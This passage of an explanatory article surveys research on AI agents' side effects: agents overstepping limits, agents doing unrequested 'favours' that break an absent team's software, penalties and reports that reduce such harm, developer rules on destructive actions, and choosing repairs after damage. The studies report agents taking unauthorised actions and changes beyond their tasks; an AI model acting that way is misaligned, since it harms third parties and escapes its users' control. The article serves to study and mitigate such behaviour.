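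Asking for permission may be more useful. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the runs where they did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the model, harness, reasoning effort and subject area. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. But a causal effect would fit the design of the test, in which a simulated user refused any unauthorised action that an agent proposed.

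### Penalizing favours that harm somebody else

Agents can also cause side effects by helping each other. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) sets up shared software projects with two agents, each with its own task and files. One agent needs a change to the other's file and is supposed to send the change to a reviewer, but the reviewer stops responding. The file's owner can then make the change itself, although nobody has told it to help and it gains nothing by helping. The paper calls this a *favour*.

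Some of the tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks software owned by a team with no agent in the conversation, while a more careful change helps without breaking anything. For example, an agent that needs larger pages of data could get the owner to raise the limit for everyone, which breaks another team's service, or to add a separate limit for the agent's own service.

Agents normally earned 10 points for each of their own tests that passed. The researchers then added a penalty that took 10 points from both agents for each of the absent team's tests that failed. The instructions explained the penalty, and the agents saw a running total of their losses, but the researchers did not retrain the model. Two further versions replaced the penalty with reports of the failures the agents' earlier changes had caused.

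The next table covers 200 trap tasks in each condition, all with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The numbers of favours follow from the published percentages.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours | Harmless favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty or reports | 77.5% | 43.9% | 68 | 87 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 34 | 107 |
| Reports of failed tests | 82.5% | 25.5% | 42 | 123 |
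| Reports that also identify the exact change | 87.0% | 20.7% | 36 | 138 |

With the penalty, the share of completed favours that broke something for the absent team fell from 43.9% to 24.1%, and the share of tasks with any favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty therefore halved the number of harmful favours, from 68 to 34. Choudhury and colleagues note that it worked partly by reducing cooperation, and in one of their examples an owner stopped making a change that had been safe. But harmless favours became more common overall, so the agents mostly learned to help more carefully.

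The effect of the points themselves is hard to separate out because the agents also learned from the penalty that the absent team had tests and that some had failed. When agents received reports but lost no points, harm fell by about as much, and they helped each other more often. The agents may have mainly lacked information about the harm rather than a reason to avoid it.

This was also much easier than penalizing impact in general because, as in the gridworlds, the researchers knew in advance which harm to look for.

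A plain instruction came closer to the original idea of low impact. In a separate comparison that mixed traps with harmless tasks, the researchers told agents not to make "any change that your own assigned task does not need", which is almost exactly a ban on side effects. Favours fell from 86% of tasks to none, and the owners still completed their work. But the agents that needed help could no longer finish their tasks while the reviewer was away. When the reviewer was always available, agents did no favours even without the rule, and the ones that needed changes completed 93% of their tasks.

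The wording of the rule mattered a great deal. When the researchers told agents only to send their requests to the reviewer, the agents stopped asking each other directly. But owners could still see the requests in a shared channel and did favours in 61% of tasks. About 44% of the favours on trap tasks did harm, the same share as without the rule.

The choice of model mattered even more than the penalty. In the main experiment, which had no penalty, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did favours in about 29% of tasks, and at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks did harm. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the harmful share reached 75.2% in one condition. So a model that already tends to look for safe changes may need a penalty much less than other models do.

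### Are developers' written rules impact penalties?

AI companies also publish general rules for their models. By late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, included a section on controlling side effects and telling users about them. In January 2026, Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, called for special care with destructive actions, on the grounds that stopping for a person's confirmation is usually most worth the delay just before such an action.

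These passages rely mainly on the model's judgment. Like a user's instruction, they don't specify the baseline, the measure of impact or the penalty weight. The model has to decide what counts as destructive and when a delay is worthwhile. This avoids some failures of simple formulas. For example, a model with good judgment would not put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt.

However, such rules are hard to test. A program can check whether an agent asked before every deletion, but not whether it always used good judgment. The rules also help only if the model follows them in unfamiliar situations. Models from both companies overstepped in the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues.

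Developers can combine the two approaches by leaving most decisions to the model but enforcing a few precise rules with separate software. For example, an agent could decide how to reorganise a folder, while the software blocks any permanent deletion until the user approves it. This would not require a general measure of impact, but somebody would still have to list the actions that need approval. Users who receive too many requests may also start approving them without reading them.

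### Repairing damage afterwards

When prevention fails, an agent may be able to repair some of the damage. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how it should choose among repairs. Suppose an agent installs a software update that turns out to be malicious. It could disconnect the computer, remove the harmful program, restore a backup, or wipe the disk. Wiping the disk may be the most thorough, but it could destroy files the attack had not damaged.

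The researchers showed people pairs of repair plans and collected 1,130 comparisons. People rated each plan on qualities such as speed, thoroughness, respect for the user's choices and avoidance of new harm, then chose the better one. They tended to prefer quick repairs aimed at the main problem over more thorough, long-term ones, although their priorities varied with the situation.

Li and colleagues used these choices to train a model that ranks an agent's proposed repairs. They tested it on 50 computer tasks that begin after something has gone wrong, such as personal data being exposed or files being lost. Human judges rated the resulting repairs 120 Elo points above those of the same agent without the ranking, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about two thirds of direct comparisons.

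Unlike harmful offsetting, this approach aims to undo only the damage, and people's preferences guide the choice of repair. But it assumes that the harm has already been detected. Detection is easy when thousands of files vanish and much harder when an agent has quietly changed a few numbers in a spreadsheet. Some harm also can't be repaired, such as the loss of the only copy of a file.

People also disagreed about what a good repair is. When two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was only 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. A ranking based on average preferences may therefore suit many users badly, since one user may want the agent to restore everything at once while another may want it to stop and touch nothing more.
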